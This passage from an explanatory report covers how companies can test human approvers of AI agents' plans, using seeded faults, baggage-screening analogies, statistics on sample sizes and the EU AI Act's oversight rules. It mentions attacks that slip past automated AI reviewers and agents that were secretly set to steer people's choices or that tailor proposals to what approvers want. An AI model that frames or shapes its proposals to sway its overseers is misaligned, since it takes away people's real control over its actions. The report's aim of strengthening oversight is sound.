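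When the altered copy is ready, the approval system pauses the agent, stores the real proposal and shows the approver the copy instead. Approving the copy must not release anything. Anthropic met this requirement in its experiment with 1,053 testers by changing only the text of the prompt. The system records the approver's answer, reason, confidence and response time. It then reveals the fault and presents the real proposal for a decision.

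An approver can reject a bad plan for a reason unrelated to its fault. If the approver objects that the plan is hard to read, the agent will return a tidier plan with the same table missing. The company should count a catch only if the approver's answer would have stopped or corrected the fault.

Live seeding suits permission prompts because they are frequent. The migration has only one plan review and one final deletion, so the company would need a library of proposals from earlier projects for approvers to review a few at a time. These reviews are less realistic because approvers know no live database is at stake.

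Few tests of this kind have been published. According to Pistillo and colleagues, outside testers have planted failures in agents' work to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers miss, but nobody has published a comparable test of the staff who review what those systems flag.

### Fake threats in airport baggage

Many airports test their baggage screeners this way. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake image. The idea is older than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

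Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose catch rate on fakes was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

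However, screeners caught a larger share of the projected fakes than of the items in covert tests (79%), so a score of 90% on fakes doesn't mean that a screener would catch 90% of real threats. Some fakes are easy to catch because they look artificial, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners search images from an airport where about one fake in six had this flaw. They estimate that removing the flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. So even if a company removes the obvious giveaways from the faults it plants in an agent's plans, those faults may still be easier to catch than the agent's own.

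The fakes may make screeners better, but this is less certain. There is good reason to expect it, because people miss things that rarely appear, and the fakes appeared in 2.9% of bags at this airport, far more often than real bombs do. The catch rate on fakes rose over the four years. The airport replaced at least 10% of the pictures every year, but Buser and colleagues still couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better detection and how much from familiarity with the pictures. They also had no similar airport without fakes for comparison.

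A company can avoid the familiarity problem by keeping some faults out of training, because improvement on unseen faults is much better evidence that a checkpoint works than improvement on familiar ones. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, did this when it tested Anthropic's machine reviewer. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo then tested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On that set, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

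Seeding also changes the conditions it measures. If 2% of proposals are bad and the company plants faults in another 3%, approvers see bad proposals more than twice as often as before. They may become more alert, then relax again when the test ends. The measured catch rate therefore applies to a checkpoint with seeding in place, which is a reason to keep seeding.

### How many faults a test needs

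If an approver catches 15 of 20 seeded faults, the measured catch rate is 75%, but chance alone could have moved it a long way. A standard 95% interval for a measured rate p from n faults is

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

For 15 out of 20, this gives roughly 53% to 89%. For 75 out of 100, it gives 66% to 82%.

Even the wide interval can be enough for some decisions. With the earlier figures for the final deletion, the checkpoint is worth about $490 if the approver catches 53% of bad deletions and about $840 if the approver catches 89%, so the company should keep it either way.

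Suppose the company considers a catch rate of 75% useful and one of 50% too weak. It could plant 23 faults and require at least 16 catches. An approver with a true catch rate of 50% would pass this test about 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 75% about 80% of the time. Telling 75% from 60% with similar confidence takes about 60 faults. Comparing two versions of an approval screen takes more faults, because both rates are uncertain. The company would need about 58 faults for each version if the true rates are 50% and 75%, and about 150 for each if they are 60% and 75%.

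These numbers assume that every decision is independent, but one careless approver can miss ten faults for the same reason. If m decisions come from each person and their results have a correlation of ρ, n faults are worth only about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Forty faults split among four approvers, with a correlation of 0.1, are worth about 21. It is better to spread the faults over more people, as long as those people will do the real reviewing.

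An overall rate can also hide a serious weakness. Imagine that the company plants ten faults of each kind:

| Fault | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | 10 of 10 | 72–100% |
| Excessive access | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Unwanted choice | 8 of 10 | 49–94% |
| Omission | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| All | 30 of 40 | 60–86% |

The overall rate of 75% depends on the company having planted equal numbers of each kind of mistake. If 70% of the agent's real mistakes were omissions and the other kinds made up 10% each, the same approvers would catch about 48% of them. The company should therefore report the catch rate for each kind separately and weight the results by how often the agent makes that kind of mistake and how much damage the mistake does. Large differences are realistic, as Dissanayake and colleagues found with silent defects.

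The test also needs enough sound proposals to measure the false rejection rate. If approvers accept all 20 sound proposals in a test, their true false rejection rate could be as high as 16%. At that rate, they would stop about eight good proposals for every bad one the agent made if 2% of proposals were bad.

### What to tell the approvers

Approvers should know that the company plants faults and what it does with the results, but not when a fault is coming. Testing people secretly would be unfair, and they would probably find out the first time the system revealed a planted fault. But people who expect a test may review more carefully, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded tests probably overstate how often approvers catch real faults for this reason. This matters less when testing is continuous, because approvers also review real proposals with the extra care.

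The company should also promise not to judge individuals on a handful of faults. Psychologists measure a test's reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Multiplying the number of items by k changes the reliability r to

$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

Buser and colleagues found that this formula fitted the airport's data well. When the average catch rate on fakes was below 90%, a screener needed about 100 fakes for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Twenty fakes would give a reliability of only about 0.32, so about two-thirds of the variation between screeners would be noise. Guidelines recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, which took more than 200 fakes on average. Few approvers of migration plans will see that many, so the company should use the results to improve the checkpoint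 and leave them out of performance reviews.

Showing approvers the faults they missed seems sensible. Participants in the silent-defect experiment did better after feedback, although practice may explain the improvement. The feedback should be true. *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012) reports that false information about their misses led people to find more rare targets, but a company that tried this would get a less useful measure, and its approvers would have good reason to distrust later results.

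Feedback can also lead people to miss real problems. Buser and colleagues note that screeners may assume a bag is safe once they learn from the system that it contains no fake. Likewise, an approver who has just caught a planted fault may approve the real proposal that follows without checking it carefully. Giving the real proposal to another approver would avoid this.

### Comparing tasks with and without the checkpoint

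Seeding shows whether approvers catch faults, but not whether the company ends up better off. Someone else might have caught the same faults later, or people might check the finished work less because they know someone approved the plan, as did some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed. To account for these effects, the company can randomly assign similar tasks to run with or without the checkpoint, then compare damage, delay and hours of work.

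Researchers tried a version of this with agents in the experiment on everyday tasks where only some participants could edit the plans, but the experiment was a simulation with an old model. Anthropic compared real sessions that used manual approval with real sessions that used its machine reviewer, but it didn't assign users to the two modes at random.

Real failures are too rare for most companies to run this test on ordinary work. If 2% of tasks go wrong without the checkpoint and 0.5% with it, the company needs about 860 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a test environment where the company makes half of the tasks go wrong, about 23 in each group would be enough. But approvers who see so many bad proposals will become suspicious, so the test will overstate how well the checkpoint works.

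The group without the checkpoint should keep its other protections, such as backups and the machine reviewer, because the test is meant to measure what the approver adds to them. For the final deletion, the company should run both groups on duplicates of the payment terms so that the test doesn't delete the real ones.

### Changing the wording or the approver's wishes

Another test measures how much the agent's framing influences the decision. The company writes two accurate accounts of the same proposal and shows each to a random half of the approvers. For the migration, one could read "The agent will move all 140 tables in use and skip 200 unused ones." The other could read "The agent will move 140 of the 340 tables, and the later deletion will destroy the only copy of the other 200."

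If 90% approve after reading the first account and 60% after the second, the wording determines the answer for at least 30% of approvers. The true share could be higher, because some people may approve only after reading the second account, which narrows the gap between the two rates. Equal approval rates wouldn't prove that approvers have control, since people who approve everything will do so under either wording. The company should therefore run the test on both a sound plan and a faulty one. A good approver accepts the sound plan and refuses the faulty one, whichever account they read.

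*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* comes close to this test. It compares approval screens, two of which held the same facts, but the difference in unsafe approvals between those two could have been chance. A stronger manipulation is to have the agent argue for a particular option. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial by Anthropic researchers in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their agent had secretly been assigned to favour. To interpret a figure like this, a company needs to know how often people would have chosen that option anyway, which it can find out by assigning the favoured option at random.

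The most direct test of real control is to change what the approver wants and see whether the result changes too. Suppose the agent has to decide how long to keep the old database after the switchover. The company tells half of the approvers that the old records matter for 30 days and the other half that they matter for 90, without telling the agent. It also varies the agent's proposal. The average results might look like this:

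| | Approver wants 30 days | Approver wants 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes 30 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Agent proposes 90 days | 75 days | 90 days |

Changing the proposal moves the result by 45 of the 60 days, and changing the approver's wishes moves it by only 15. The agent therefore has three times as much influence as the approver at this checkpoint. You couldn't learn this from an approval rate, especially if most people accept the proposal after a small amendment.

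Nobody seems to have published this full test with agents. Choi's pension experiment varied the proposal, but not what the participants wanted. In Yang's experiment with the investment letter, every participant received the same news, so there was no comparison group with different wishes. The company has to keep the approver's instructions from the agent until the agent has made its proposal. Otherwise the agent may adapt its proposal to them, and a result that matches the approver's wishes won't show that the checkpoint had any effect.

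### Measures that can mislead

Most companies will start with the figures their software already collects, but any of them can look good at a checkpoint that doesn't work. A falling approval rate or a rising number of rejections may mean that approvers are reading more carefully, but it may also mean that the agent has got worse or that a manager has asked for more rejections.

Time on screen is only a slightly better measure. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who resolved a silent defect spent longer on the task and went without typing for 62% of that time, compared with 43% for those who missed it. The people who resolved it may have been reading and thinking, but someone who left the screen open and walked away would produce the same record. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements from a watch reliably showed whether someone would resolve a defect. If a company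 rewards long reviews, people will probably take longer whether or not they read more.

Reported confidence was high in that experiment even when people had missed the defect. It becomes more useful if the company compares it with the outcome. The Brier score does this by averaging

$$(f-o)^2,$$

where f is the approver's stated probability of having decided correctly, and o is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. An approver who is 90% sure and wrong gets 0.81 for that decision, while one who is 60% sure and wrong gets 0.36. In the comparison of approval screens, the average was 0.210 with only a short description of the action and 0.143 with the screen organised around the consequence. The company can calculate this only for proposals whose quality it knows, so it still needs seeded faults.

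Even the catch rate and false rejection rate can mislead if the company combines them carelessly. The sensitivity index d′ assumes that good and bad proposals vary equally in how suspicious they look. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reviews evidence that this is wrong for baggage, where bags with a threat vary more than harmless ones. An alternative index is

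$$d_a=\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(H)-s\,\Phi^{-1}(F)\bigr),$$

where H and F are again the catch rate and the false rejection rate, and s is about 0.6 for baggage. Take one approver who catches 75% of faults with 2% false rejections, and another who catches 93% with 20%. The first has the higher d′ (2.7 against 2.3), but the second has a slightly higher d_a (2.4 against 2.3). Nobody knows the right value of s for agents' proposals, so the company should publish both rates and treat either index as a rough guide.

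### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed it to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives August 2, 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products. The stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that screens job applicants would be covered, but one that moves an ordinary company's customer records probably wouldn't be.

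*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

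Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require anyone to measure one. A provider could explain automation bias in a manual without learning whether its readers catch more errors. In Skitka's experiment, teaching people about the bias didn't reduce the number of events they missed. The law article *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce, and that its focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

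Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the required level of understanding is also vague. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work at an AI developer and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If these people can't, work that depends on it stops until they can. This is still a proposal. In the migration, an auditor could ask the administrator how the agent decided that 200 tables were unused. This would expose an administrator who had approved the agent's work without understanding it, but one who could explain the rule perfectly might still not know that the invoicing program runs once a month. The audit would therefore complement seeded faults but couldn't replace them.

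Regulators in other fields already demand measured performance from human checkers. According to Buser and colleagues, the EU prescribes extra training for baggage screeners whose catch rate on fake threats falls below a threshold. In the United States, clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose contents the regulator knows but they don't, or face sanctions, as Pistillo and colleagues note. The technical standards for complying with the AI Act are still to come and could include a similar test. Until then, a company that wants to show its approvers oversee an agent effectively will have to choose its own test faults and pass mark, and should write both down before it sees the results.
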